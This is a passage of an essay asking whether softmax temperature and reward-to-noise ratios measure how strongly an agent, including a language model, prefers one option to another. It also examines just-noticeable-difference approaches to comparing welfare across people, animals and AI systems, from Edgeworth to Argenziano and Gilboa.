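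Rewards of 3 and 0 at τ = 3 produce the same choices as rewards of 1 and 0 at τ = 1. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, prove a general version of this. If the temperature changes from τ to τ′, every choice probability stays the same as long as the rewards change too:

new r(a) = r(a) + (τ′ − τ) log [π(a) / q(a)]

With an even reference q, rewards of 1 and 0 at τ = 1 produce the same choices as rewards of 1.76 and −1.24 at τ = 3, although the gap between the rewards grows from 1 to 3. An observer who sees only the choices can therefore assume any positive τ and find rewards to match.

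Even the sign of τ is an assumption. An agent with rewards of 1 and 0 and a τ of −1 takes the second option, which is worse by its own rewards, 73.1% of the time. An agent with rewards of 0 and 1 and a τ of 1 chooses with the same probabilities. Ortega and Braun call an agent that always picks the worst outcome "anti-rational". We would normally, and sensibly, say that such an agent wants the opposite outcome, but its choices alone don't establish this.

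An outsider can often change the noise as well, for instance by raising a language model's decoding temperature. That alone doesn't prevent the ratio from being a fact about the agent. A stone's weight also depends on its surroundings, yet we can compare two stones by weighing them in the same place. Likewise, if two of an agent's choices have log-odds of 3 and 1 at the same τ, the reward gap in the first is three times the gap in the second. But a stone also has a mass, which is the same everywhere, and it isn't obvious that a softmax agent has anything comparable.

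### Temperature as error

Suppose a man with a slight tremor wants to go to the fifth floor, and the lift buttons for 5 and 6 are next to each other. He presses the correct one 95.3% of the time. On a day when his hand shakes more, he presses it 73.1% of the time. His log-odds have fallen from 3 to 1, but he wants to reach the fifth floor as much as ever. If τ is error, the ratio measures how reliably an agent acts on a preference, not how strong the preference is. The ratio can even fall as the preference gets stronger, because people often shake more when a lot is at stake.

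But some random choice looks too sophisticated to be error. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* gives the example of probability matching, which researchers have observed in people and many other animals. Someone who learns that a light comes on at the left 70% of the time may predict "left" about 70% of the time. They will be right on 58% of trials, whereas someone who always predicts "left" will be right on 70%. In one comparison the paper cites, Yale students nearly always matched, while rats almost always chose the better option. Older children and adults also match more often than young children.

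If matching were a failure of execution, we would expect the students to do less of it than the rats. The students may have varied their guesses because they were looking for a pattern in the lights, but the paper leaves the cause open. These experiments show that we can't assume softmax noise is error just because the agent earns less than it could, though it may still be error in some cases.

### Temperature as part of the goal

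If training gives an agent the goal of maximising expected reward plus τ times entropy, its random choices serve that goal and aren't mistakes, because it gives up some reward to gain entropy. τ is the reward it would give up for one more nat of entropy, and the reward gap divided by τ is the number of nats it would give up to get the better of two options.

This answers one of the objections above. An agent with rewards of 3 and 0 at τ = 3 would make all the same trades as one with rewards of 1 and 0 at τ = 1, so there is no hidden difference for an observer to miss. The ratio is a fact about the agent's priorities, but it compares two values, so a low ratio can mean the agent cares little about the reward or cares a lot about open options. To tell which, we would need to compare both with a third thing it values. If it would pay 3 credits for the better option and 9 for a nat of entropy,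 we could say that both matter to it, but entropy more. With a KL penalty, the same reasoning applies to an agent that values staying close to its default, like someone who prefers the new café but also likes routine.

The maximum-entropy objective would be a strange kind of goal. An agent that maximises expected reward never prefers a gamble to both of its possible results. The maximum-entropy agent does, because it scores 1 for always taking the better option, 0 for always taking the worse one and 1.313 for mixing them. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* remarks that maximum-entropy learning, unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, has no basis in the axioms of utility theory. We could give it one by counting the act of randomising as part of the outcome, but then the agent's preferences would no longer be only about what happens to it after it chooses.

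Designers rarely want randomness for its own sake. According to the paper, they usually add the entropy term because it helps the agent explore, connects control with probabilistic inference, or makes the training problem smoother. Many researchers also remove the randomness before they measure performance, which the paper takes as a sign that they don't ultimately want a random policy. Still, a designer's reasons for adding a term don't settle what the trained agent pursues.

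### Temperature as the cost of deliberation

Ortega and Braun begin with an antelope that has to choose a direction in which to flee. By the time it had compared every possible path, the predator would have eaten it. They model a decision as a change from a default distribution over actions to a final one, and ask what such a change should cost. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on the probability of what remains, that less probable results cost more, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Only one formula meets these conditions:

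cost = −τ log p

Narrowing eight equally likely paths to four carries a penalty of τ log 2, or about 0.69τ. Narrowing them to one takes three halvings, so the penalty is about 2.08τ. The average penalty over an agent's choices, measured from its default, is τ times the KL divergence. An agent that maximises its expected reward minus this penalty follows the softmax rule with a reference.

With an even default, rewards of 1 and 0, and τ = 1, raising the better option's share from 50% to 73.1% increases the expected reward by 0.231 and incurs a KL penalty of 0.111. The agent stops there because further deliberation would increase the penalty more than the expected reward. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes the inverse temperature as the exchange rate between bits of information and "utiles", its unit of utility.

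Ortega and Braun motivate the penalty with physics. Pushing a gas molecule into half of its box fixes one bit of information and takes work in proportion to the temperature of the surroundings. Other devices can require more work to store the same bit. For example, fixing which way a train faces takes more work than fixing which side of a coin is up. The work needed to fix a bit therefore depends on the device and its operating conditions.

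This reading could give preference strength a real unit. If we could measure deliberation in seconds, and one nat took two seconds, a gap of 1τ would be worth two seconds of thought to the agent. But losing a second may matter a great deal to the agent. The antelope may choose its direction almost at random even though it strongly prefers to stay alive. Its reward gap is large, but every moment it spends comparing paths is also very dangerous.

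Another difficulty is that limited thinking doesn't always make behaviour depend on reward scale. In one of Ortega and Braun's examples, an agent draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest number. Each draw subtracts 0.02 from its payoff, and the agent does best to stop after about 35 draws. If the numbers were worth twice as much to it, it would do best to stop after a little over 50, so the strength of its preference would show in how long it searched. But if the agent only had time for 35 draws, doubling the value of every ball wouldn't change its behaviour, because it would still make 35 draws and keep the highest number.

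Ortega and Braun favour the agent that searches until its resources run out, because an agent that first worked out the ideal time to stop would have to solve a harder problem than the original one. The reward scale then matters only if something else, such as evolution or a designer, matches the length of the search to the stakes. Ortega and Braun also prove that the best of n draws and a softmax choice at τ = 1/n become close as n grows. This is weak support for treating the two as equivalent, since both almost always pick the best option when n is large.

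*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) likewise describes deliberation as a search that gradually rules options out, in which the agent maximises expected utility subject to a limit on how much processing it can do. If that limit is fixed, it works like a developer's KL budget, so multiplying the stakes of every choice by the same factor won't make the agent more decisive.

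In 2015, Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived the logit rule from a model in which finding out what the options are worth reduces an agent's utility. The agent starts with some beliefs and loses τ units of utility for each nat by which it expects to reduce its uncertainty before choosing. If it has no reason to expect one option to be better than another, it follows the ordinary softmax rule. Otherwise its earlier beliefs also affect its choice, sometimes so much that it doesn't investigate at all.

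Suppose that A is better by 1 on 75% of occasions and B is better by 1 on the other 25%. At τ = 1 this agent takes A every time without checking which option is better, because the expected gain from checking is too small to justify the effort. If the rewards triple, checking becomes worthwhile, and the agent takes the better option 95.3% of the time. Its overall share of A falls from 100% to 78%. An observer who read the original 100% as a sign of a very strong preference for A would have been badly wrong, because the agent had too little at stake to check.

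### Temperature as a hedge

An agent may also vary its choices because it isn't sure what they are worth. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* proves that the maximum-entropy objective at τ = 1 equals the agent's expected reward against an adversary. The adversary picks a probability q(a) for each option and adds −log q(a) to that option's reward, choosing the probabilities to make the agent's expected reward as low as possible. The paper calls the reward functions the adversary can produce this way the robust set.

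With rewards of 1 and 0, an agent that always takes the better option gets 1, because the adversary gives that option a probability of 1 and hence no bonus. If the agent takes it 73.1% of the time, the adversary's best reply is to use the same probabilities. The bonuses are then 0.313 for the better option and 1.313 for the worse one, so both are worth 1.313. The agent gets at least this much on average under every reward function in the set, which is more than any other policy guarantees.

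At other temperatures the robust set contains every reward function r′ for which

Σ exp(−(r′(a) − r(a)) / τ) ≤ 1

A higher τ makes this condition harder to meet, so the set shrinks. With two options, an adversary who raises both rewards equally must raise them by at least 0.69 at τ = 1 and at least 2.08 at τ = 3. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) find the same thing in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* and call it somewhat surprising, since one would expect an agent that randomises more to hedge against a larger set.

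Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, get the opposite result by starting from a KL penalty with reference q. Their condition is

Σ q(a) exp((r(a) − r′(a)) / τ) ≤ 1

The original rewards always meet this condition. The adversary can now lower one reward if it raises another by enough, and a higher τ lets it lower rewards further. If the reference policy gives two options equal probability and τ = 3, the adversary can lower the better one's reward by 1 if it raises the worse one's by at least 1.51. At τ = 1, it can't lower the better one's reward by that much, however much it raises the other.

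The two results are consistent. With n options and a uniform reference, the set for the entropy bonus is the set for the KL penalty with τ log n added to every reward. Adding the same constant to every option's reward doesn't affect a one-off choice, so both versions recommend the same policy. We therefore can't tell from an agent's choices whether a higher τ means that it is hedging against more reward functions or fewer. Brekelmans and colleagues' version seems the better account of a hedge, because its set includes the original rewards and some less favourable ones. Under the entropy bonus, every reward function in the set gives each option at least its original reward, so the agent wouldn't be guarding against lower rewards.

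In both versions, multiplying the rewards and τ by the same constant scales the adversary's changes by that constant and does not change the policy. The ratio therefore measures a reward gap relative to the size of the errors the agent guards against, which makes it closer to a measure of confidence than of desire.

Another example from *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* makes this clear. A cookie is in one of two jars, and the agent looks in one jar at a time until it finds the cookie. It doesn't remember where it has looked, so if it always tries the same jar, it may never succeed. The paper shows that the expected number of tries is lowest when the agent chooses each jar with probability proportional to the square root of the probability that the cookie is there. If that probability is 80% for the left jar and 20% for the right, the agent should look left two thirds of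 the time. It then needs 1.8 tries on average, compared with 2 if it tosses a coin or looks left 80% of the time.

Its log-odds of 0.69 in favour of the left jar reflect only its beliefs. It wants the cookie equally in either jar, and making the cookie ten times as valuable wouldn't change where it looks. (An agent with a memory would do better still. It would look left and then, if necessary, right, which takes 1.2 tries on average.)

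Experiments suggest that random policies provide some protection. Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots with and without an entropy bonus and then changed the task. In one test, the robot had to put a peg into a hole, and they searched for the worst place to move the hole. Both robots coped with small moves, but when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the robot trained with the entropy bonus still succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the hole. This shows that entropy can work as a hedge, though not that any particular agent's temperature is there for that purpose.

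Oddly, an agent trained as their theory prescribes would also behave the same at any reward scale, even with τ fixed. To guarantee a high reward when the environment changes, they train the agent on the logarithm of the reward, divided by the number of steps, plus a term for the randomness of the environment. Multiplying the original rewards by ten adds the same constant to the training reward at every step, which doesn't change the policy because all episodes have the same length.

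### Telling the readings apart

Both readings use the same objective, so the mathematics doesn't determine which is right. Pedro Ortega co-wrote both the paper that treats the KL term as a measure of the resources used in deliberation and the one that treats it as an adversary. The readings differ on what should make an agent more decisive while its rewards stay the same.

| What τ is | The ratio compares the reward gap with | What should raise the ratio |
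|---|---|---|
| Error | The size of the agent's slips | Steadier execution |
| Part of the goal | The value of a nat of entropy | A change in what the agent values |
| Cost of deliberation | The price of a nat of deliberation | More time or computing power |
| Hedge | The errors in reward that it guards against | Better information about the rewards |

We can therefore try to change only the noise and see whether other signs of strength change too. If the man in the lift would climb as many stairs as usual to reach the fifth floor on a shaky day, his lower log-odds that day come from errors in execution. But he may also want to get there less if he would climb fewer stairs than usual.

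A ratio is also more plausibly a trait of the agent if it stays about the same when we reword the question or add an irrelevant option. Language models do badly on this test, as the experiment with an inferior third portfolio showed. Buchanan and Foster liken a forced one-token answer to fast, intuitive human judgement. Such an answer leaves no room to deliberate, so its noise can hardly reflect a decision about how long to think. Llama 8B became more decisive after explaining itself, which fits the deliberation reading better, although Gemma 2 barely changed.

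It also matters whether the agent's own processing uses τ. In the earlier two-path example, path A gives a reward of 1 and path B gives none but leads to ten continuations. An agent that plans to maximise reward and then makes softmax errors with τ = 1 takes path A 73.1% of the time. A maximum-entropy agent with the same τ takes it 21.4% of the time, because it also values the entropy available on path B. A strong preference for path B is evidence that the agent values open options. A 73.1% share for path A doesn't show that the agent plans without τ, since an agent with a KL penalty and a uniform reference also takes path A that often.

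### Agents without noise of their own

Researchers who train a maximum-entropy robot often replace its random actions with the mean action afterwards. If τ represented error, this corrects it, and the robot now does what it prefers. If entropy was part of the goal, the robot still plans for entropy, because τ helped to shape its values, but its actions no longer have any. For example, it chooses path B because that path offers ten options, and then always takes the same one.

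If the randomness was a hedge, removing it lowers the reward the agent is guaranteed. With rewards of 1 and 0, τ = 1 and an even reference, the softmax agent has an expected reward of 0.731 and is guaranteed at least 0.620 against Brekelmans and colleagues' adversary. An agent that always takes the better option has an expected reward of 1, but its guarantee falls to 0.307. On this reading, the robot is perfectly consistent because someone removed its hedge, not because its preferences became stronger.

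A language model differs from the robot because the software that adds the noise was never part of the model's calculations. The decoding temperature therefore can't reflect anything the model values or guards against in that choice. It most resembles an error made by someone other than the model. Any fact about the model here would be in the logits.

Logits arguably have a natural unit, because developers usually train a model on probabilities calculated at a temperature of 1. That is a reasonable basis for reporting results at that temperature, but it doesn't mean that a logit gap measures desire. When a model has learned only to predict text, the gap between two words reflects how often each one appears in similar contexts. After training with a KL penalty, the gap combines the reference model's gap with the difference in reward divided by τ, and the finished model doesn't have to represent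 the reward or τ separately.

### Desire as force and desire as reward

Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire strong. In *Motivation and Agency* (2003), Alfred Mele defends the idea that desires have motivational strength, roughly their power to make someone try to act on them. A familiar objection is that the idea is empty, because we would call a desire the strongest whenever it won. Softmax behaviour suggests an answer, since a desire can be stronger without winning every time, and we can use the log-odds to predict how often it will win.

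But the source of the noise determines what the log-odds measure. If the noise is a tremor, it interferes after the man's desire has had its effect, and the desire is stronger than his log-odds suggest. If the desires themselves fluctuate, as when someone really does want the sandwich more on some days, the person acts on the stronger desire every time. With a gap of 1 and τ = 1, the desire for the usually less attractive option is then stronger on 26.9% of occasions, and the ratio of the gap to τ is a good summary of how the two desires compare in strength over time.

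The log-odds also show only the difference in how strongly someone wants two options. Someone torn between two things they badly want may choose as evenly as someone who hardly cares about either. To tell these cases apart, we would have to add the option of doing nothing, or put an obstacle in the way and see whether the person persists.

Timothy Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), argues that motivation is only a usual effect of desire. On his view, to desire something is to represent it in a way that makes it count as a reward for one's own learning, and the desire is stronger the more it contributes to the reward signal. In the model that Huys and colleagues used for anhedonia, this strength corresponds to reward sensitivity, ρ, not to τ. If a drug doubled both ρ and τ in one person, their choices would stay the same, but their desire for money would be stronger in Schroeder's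 sense.

On Schroeder's account, the reward scale can affect how a pure maximiser learns, but only relative to something that doesn't grow with it, such as starting values above zero or the initial weights of a neural network. The problem of the unit therefore arises in learning rather than in choice. If an agent updates its values in proportion to its prediction errors, making all rewards a thousand times larger makes every error a thousand times larger. But if the values start at zero, they grow by the same factor, and the agent learns to make the same choices at the same speed.

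The account also may not apply to a finished language model. Its weights no longer change, so it no longer learns from a reward signal, and the signal it learned from during training came from a separate program. By this standard the model seems to have no desires, however strongly its logits favour one option, unless something in its processing during a conversation plays the same role as reward learning.

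### A temperature of zero

As τ approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit for every reward gap, however small.

| τ | Better option chosen, gap of 0.01 | Better option chosen, gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 99.995% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | over 99.999% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | over 99.999% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

An agent at τ = 0 always chooses the better option, and it makes more sense to explain this by saying that nothing prevents it from finding that option than by saying that its preferences are infinitely strong. Similarly, a shopper who can compare prices without effort will always pick the tin of soup that costs a penny less, even if the penny matters little to them. If the ratio were the strength of a preference, a user could make all of a model's preferences infinitely strong by setting its decoding temperature to zero, including its preference between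 two nearly identical words. Ortega and Braun describe the agent at τ = 0 as perfectly rational, so perfect rationality would then mean caring infinitely about everything.

The limit is also awkward for exact ties. At τ = 0, the agent has no reason to prefer either of two options with equal rewards, but a difference of a billionth is enough to make it choose the better option 100% of the time. If τ is much larger than that difference, the odds change only slightly.

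The relative strength of an agent's preferences depends less on temperature than the ratio of strength to noise does. At every positive τ, the log-odds for the gap of 1 are a hundred times those for the gap of 0.01. At τ = 0, the agent's choices between the plain options no longer show how much larger one gap is than the other, and Buchanan and Foster note that only the ranking of a language model's options remains. But an observer can still infer the relative sizes of the gaps from a pure maximiser's choices among gambles, as with the rewards of 0, 7 and 10.

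## Comparing strength between agents

An agent's choices among gambles can show how its reward gaps compare with one another, but not how they compare with another agent's. Comparing agents requires a shared unit. The reward-to-noise ratio looks like a candidate because it has no units. Since 1881, economists have been proposing a similar measure, the just-noticeable difference, which is the smallest gap that a chooser detects at a stated rate.

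### Edgeworth's unit of pleasure

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth wanted to add up the pleasures of different people. His unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that someone can perceive, and he assumed that every such increase has the same value, whoever feels it. The total then depends on how many units there are, how long they last and how many people feel them.

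Edgeworth admitted that he couldn't prove the assumption, but he gave an argument for the case of a single person. Suppose someone prefers one just perceivable increase to another. The preferred one must be more pleasurable, but then it contains at least two perceivable increases, not one. The argument doesn't extend to two people, because nobody can feel both people's increases and compare them. Edgeworth replied that we are less certain about other people's pleasures than about our own, but can make up for this by averaging over more observations. Averaging removes random errors, but if one person's smallest perceivable increase is larger than another's, no number of observations will reveal it.

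The unit led Edgeworth to recommend unequal shares. According to Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, he took part of the idea from the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner, who noted that the two parts of 12 with the largest product are 6 and 6. If each person's pleasure is the logarithm of their share, total pleasure is highest when each gets 6. But if the first person gets twice as much pleasure from any share, the total is highest when they get 8 and the other gets 4. Edgeworth's general rule was that people with more capacity for pleasure should have more means and more pleasure. He made an exception for famine, when shares should be nearly equal even among unequal people, because refined pleasures can't make up for extreme deprivation.

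### From pleasure to choice

Later economists replaced perceived pleasure with choice. In 1952, Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz assumed that each person can sort outcomes into a finite number of levels and notices no difference between outcomes on the same level. They required that society prefer what everyone prefers, that it not matter which person is on which level, and that a one-level move count the same from any starting level.

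It follows that society should add up the levels. Suppose outcome X puts two people on levels 5 and 2, and outcome Y puts them on levels 4 and 3. Since starting points don't matter, we can subtract 4 from the first person's levels and 2 from the second's. This leaves 1 and 0 for X, and 0 and 1 for Y. The two outcomes now differ only in who is on the higher level, so they are equally good. Adding up the original levels gives the same result, since the total is 7 in both outcomes.

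In 1975, Yew-Kwang Ng reached the same rule from a principle that resembles majority voting. If nobody prefers Y to X and at least half of the people prefer X to Y, then X is better for society. (The wording is slightly different for an odd number of people.) He also assumed that people can't detect very small differences and that social welfare varies smoothly with their utilities. If one of two people gains slightly more than one noticeable step and the other loses slightly less than one, only the first notices, so the change is better for society under this principle. The same is true if their roles are reversed. Both results can hold from every starting point only if each person's step counts equally towards social welfare.

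Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, start from Duncan Luce's observation that someone may be unable to tell coffee with one grain of sugar from coffee with two, or two grains from three, and yet clearly prefer some amounts of sugar to others. Luce therefore assumed that a person prefers x to y only when the utility difference u(x) − u(y) exceeds a threshold δ. If we double all the utilities, we have to double δ too, so the number of steps of size δ between two outcomes stays the same.

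Argenziano and Gilboa give society a threshold of its own, δ₀, and make one main assumption, which they call Consistency. When only one person's bundle of goods changes, society prefers the new bundle exactly when that person does. Society must then notice an improvement at the same point as the person. A rise of δᵢ in person i's utility therefore raises society's utility by δ₀, whatever everyone else has. Adding up such steps gives

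u₀ = c + Σ (δ₀/δᵢ) uᵢ

where c is a constant. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their threshold. The formula holds for outcomes that are a whole number of steps apart for everyone. In between, society's utility only has to rise when someone's utility does.

Part of Consistency makes society indifferent to a change that the person affected can't notice. Without this requirement, society could give some people extra weight, or combine utilities in a way other than adding them. Ng points out that the axiom also assumes that people care only about their own goods, since otherwise a change to one person's bundle affects others. He suggests holding other people's utilities fixed instead of their bundles. He also explains that his "unweighted" rule and Argenziano and Gilboa's "weighted" one are the same, because he divides utilities by the thresholds before adding them.

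### Two agents with the same reward gap

A softmax agent has a threshold of this kind. It chooses the better of two options 75% of the time when the log-odds are 1.10, so one noticeable step is a reward gap of 1.10τ. Two agents might both have a reward gap of 1, with τ = 1 for the first and τ = 0.1 for the second. The gap then spans 0.91 steps for the first agent and 9.1 for the second, so the second agent's preference gets ten times the weight.

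| τ | Better option chosen, gap of 1 | Size of one step | Steps in a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.11 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | over 99.999% | 0.011 | 91 |
| 0.001 | over 99.999% | 0.0011 | 910 |

If only one of the two agents can have its better option, the rule favours the second. If they share 12 units of a good, and the value to each agent is the logarithm of its share, the rule gives the second agent 10.9 units and the first 1.1.

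The 75% threshold is a convention, and changing it doesn't affect the comparison as long as both agents follow the softmax rule. At 90%, the gap spans 0.46 steps for one agent and 4.6 for the other, so the ratio is still ten. The choice of threshold does matter if the agents' errors follow different distributions. Suppose one agent has softmax errors, the other has normal errors, and their steps at 75% are the same size. At 99%, the softmax agent's step is about 21% larger, so the preferences of the agent with normal errors get about 21% more weight.

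We have been assuming that the two agents have the same reward gap, but their behaviour shows only their reward-to-noise ratios. The number of steps is this ratio divided by 1.10, so counting steps means treating the ratio as the strength of a preference. That is convenient if the ratio is all there is to how much an agent cares. But if the second agent cares as much as the first and only makes fewer mistakes, counting steps gives it ten times too much weight.

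### Is finer discrimination a greater claim?

A well-known objection, usually associated with the economist Kenneth Arrow, is that being able to distinguish more levels doesn't give someone a greater claim on resources. For the same rise in temperature, the liquid in a thermometer marked in tenths of a degree passes ten times as many marks as the liquid in one marked in whole degrees. Similarly, someone who distinguishes ten levels between two outcomes may have no more at stake than someone who distinguishes only one.

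Argenziano and Gilboa argue that counting steps often fits our moral intuitions. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres from the car park, while a healthy driver may not. Someone who is starving notices ten cents' worth of bread, while someone who spends $500 a day would hardly notice another dollar. In these cases, the more sensitive person also has the greater need. But it seems to be the need that justifies the claim, and a person can have the need without the sensitivity. A man with nerve damage in his hands may be unable to tell warm water from scalding water, though the scalding water injures him as badly as it would anyone else.

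Argenziano and Gilboa also discuss a case that goes against their rule. An exquisite bottle of wine and an ordinary one must be divided between a connoisseur and someone who knows nothing about wine. The rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle because the connoisseur notices many steps between the two. They think this seems unfair because the novice could learn to appreciate good wine, perhaps if they could afford to drink it. If the calculation includes later years, giving the novice good wine now may be worthwhile because they would enjoy it more later.

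A simplified version of their model shows when this works. Suppose two bottles of good wine are available in each of two years. The connoisseur's enjoyment of w bottles is log(1 + w) each year. The beginner doesn't enjoy good wine in the first year, but after drinking w bottles that year, they enjoy any amount in the second year 2(1 − e^(−w)) times as much as the connoisseur would. If the connoisseur gets all the wine, total enjoyment over both years is 2.20. If they have one bottle each in the first year and share the second year's wine in the best way, it is 2.28. If the beginner learns only a quarter as well, with 0.5 in place of 2, total enjoyment is highest when the connoisseur gets all four bottles. The reply therefore works for fast learners, but the original objection still applies to someone who can't learn.

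Ng addresses a related worry, that adding up utilities neglects people who are badly off. He replies that a dollar already counts for more when it goes to a poor person because it brings them more utility, so giving their utility extra weight would count the same consideration twice. This is a reasonable defence of adding, but it assumes that one person's step is worth as much as another's, which Arrow denies. The assumption is more plausible for Edgeworth's steps in felt pleasure than for steps in choice. Someone who can feel more levels of pleasure might well have more pleasure to gain, whereas a softmax agent's steps reflect only how often it picks each option.

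The proposal's history also gives some reason for caution. Baccini describes how Edgeworth, in an 1877 book, made capacity for pleasure depend on a being's place in the "order of evolution". Edgeworth held that a gorilla called Mr. Pongo should count for less than a person, and he applied the same reasoning to human races, sexes and classes. In *Mathematical Psychics* he concluded that, in the ideal case, people below a certain capacity should have no children. The historian Peter Newman thought that Edgeworth had added social Darwinism to a harmless utilitarian theory, while Baccini argues that Edgeworth built the theory to justify inequality from the start. On either view, Edgeworth assumed his ranking rather than measuring anyone's just-noticeable differences. His formula then made the case for unequal shares look scientific, and it would do the same for assumptions about machines.

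### Whoever sets τ sets the weight

Like the reward-to-noise ratio, the number of steps in any fixed reward gap grows without limit as τ approaches zero. At τ = 0.001, one agent's gap of 1 counts for as much as the same gap in a thousand agents with τ = 1. At τ = 0, the agent would outweigh any number of noisier agents, even when its two options were almost equally good. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires positive thresholds. If every agent had a threshold of zero, Argenziano and Gilboa's axiom would only require society to agree with an agent when nobody else is affected, and the agents' steps could no longer serve as a common unit.

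Nobody can reduce the noise in a person's choices to near zero. Coffee or a good night's sleep might make someone choose more consistently, and it would be odd if this gave them a larger share of the family's money, but the effect is limited. With a language model, a user could lower the decoding temperature from 1 to 0.1 between answers, which would give all of the model's one-token preferences ten times the weight.

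This also undermines the reply about learning to like wine. Argenziano and Gilboa think society may do well to spend resources on making people more sensitive, so that they later get more noticeable steps from the same goods. If the same rule covered artificial agents, lowering their temperatures would be the easiest way to improve the world.

Measuring every agent at the same τ would not prevent this, because a developer can still choose the reward scale. If a developer multiplies all the rewards by ten before training a model with a fixed KL weight, the model's preferences will span ten times as many steps. A KL budget sets the number of steps more directly. In the earlier two-option example, a budget of 0.111 nats always gives a gap of 0.91 steps.

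### Giving every agent the same range or variance

Another approach is to rescale each agent's rewards before adding them up. Range normalisation gives an agent's worst option 0 and its best option 1:

(r(a) − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

Variance normalisation divides the rewards by their standard deviation across the options, much as GRPO does within a group of answers. If we measure the rewards in units of τ, both the rewards and their standard deviation are divided by τ, so it cancels. The reward scale cancels too, so changing either one can't increase an agent's weight.

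Suppose two agents must agree on one of three options, P, Q and R. The first agent has τ = 0.1 and rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The second has τ = 1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5.

| Rule | Total for P | Total for Q | Total for R | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticeable steps | 9.1 | 0.91 | 0.46 | P |
| Noticeable steps, temperatures exchanged | 0.91 | 9.1 | 4.6 | Q |
| Equal ranges | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | P or Q |
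| Equal variances | 2.12 | 2.45 | 1.22 | Q |

Swapping the temperatures reverses the first result but doesn't affect the last two rows. Variance normalisation favours the second agent because one of its options is halfway between the others, which makes its standard deviation smaller relative to its range.

Both methods depend on which options are on the list. Suppose we add an option that the first agent rates at −9 and the second at 0. The first agent's range is now 10, so its preference for P over Q shrinks from 1 to 0.1, and Q wins clearly under range normalisation. Adding an option that neither agent wanted has settled the choice between P and Q. Whoever writes the list can therefore influence the result, as can whoever sets τ when we count steps.

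A more basic problem is that these methods assume every agent has the same amount at stake. If one person is choosing between treatment and death, and another, who barely cares, is choosing between two shades of white paint, range normalisation gives both preferences a strength of 1. If an agent is completely indifferent between all its options, the formula divides by zero.

Fischer and Sebo discuss a similar assumption about welfare, that every being has the same range. In the simplest model, every being's worst possible state is −1 and its best is 1. An elephant that is 10% as badly off as it could be then scores −0.1, while an ant that is 50% as badly off as it could be scores −0.5, so the ant is worse off. But if the elephant's range is from −0.9 to 0.9 and the ant's is only from −0.009 to 0.009, they score −0.09 and −0.0045, and the elephant is worse off. These ranges are made up, but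 the example shows that assuming equal ranges can change which animal counts as worse off.

Hausman's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* distinguishes how fully the world satisfies two people's preferences from how well off they are. Range normalisation is easier to defend as a way to compare preference satisfaction than as a way to compare well-being. It can also be a fair way to share influence, for the same reason that each voter gets one vote regardless of how much they care about the election. But equal votes are a poor guide to who has most to lose, and a developer could gain influence by creating more agents.

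Measuring preferences in money avoids some of these problems. The price at which an agent is indifferent to buying an option doesn't depend on τ, and we don't have to assume that all agents have the same range. Ng recommends treating a dollar as a dollar when judging particular projects, and using general taxes and benefits to deal with inequality. For example, the rich might gain $8 million from a project and the poor lose $5 million. If the government then taxes the rich $7 million more and gives the poor $6 million more, both groups end up $1 million better off. Ng accepts that we still need to compare utilities to decide how much to redistribute. For artificial agents the difficulty comes earlier, because someone has to decide how many credits each one starts with and what those credits can buy.

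### Comparing people, animals and machines

We can compare the experiences of different animals using observable signs such as behaviour or the brain's capacity to process information. Fischer and Sebo explain that this relies on the animals' experiences having broadly similar structures, functions and origins. If an AI system has experiences at all, they may differ from ours in all three respects. A sign that works for dogs and elephants might then be uninformative about a machine, and the two kinds of experience might not be comparable even in principle.

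Fischer and Sebo are nevertheless cautiously optimistic. Researchers have developed rough methods for comparing the welfare of different people, and later that of different species, though some experts once thought both impossible. Those methods relied on shared biology, however, which machines lack. Fischer and Sebo also point out that a rough comparison is sometimes enough, as when a firefighter can save either an elephant or an ant. In future, AI systems might also be able to tell us about their experiences, which ants can't do, although Fischer and Sebo think scepticism about such reports is reasonable for now.

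We can count noticeable steps for any agent that makes choices, but comparing the counts doesn't show that a step means the same in each agent. A person's steps may depend on the limits of their senses, while a language model's depend partly on the software that samples its answers. We can be fairly confident that an elephant has more at stake than an ant without measuring either. Steps are little use even for rough comparisons like this, because one setting can change a language model's step count a hundredfold.

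We might also compare desires by how much attention they take up, since in people and animals a strong desire draws attention to its object and is hard to ignore. This is closer to what we ordinarily mean by wanting something badly, and an agent that chooses noisily could still score highly. But it isn't clear what would correspond to this in a language model, or whether attention has a unit that different beings share. If we could only measure it as a share of each being's own maximum, we would again be giving every being the same range of strength.

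Averaging the measures when we are unsure which is right brings back the problem of units. Suppose we give equal credence to counting steps and to equal ranges for the agents with τ = 1 and τ = 0.1. If each agent has only two options, equal ranges give both preferences a strength of 1. Averaging this with 0.91 and 9.1 steps gives 0.96 and 5.05, so the second agent's preference gets 5.3 times the weight. If we define a step by a 90% choice rate instead of 75%, the averages are 0.73 and 2.78, and it gets only 3.8 times the weight. The threshold made no difference to the relative weights when we only counted steps, but it matters here because it determines how much a step counts relative to a range, which neither theory specifies.
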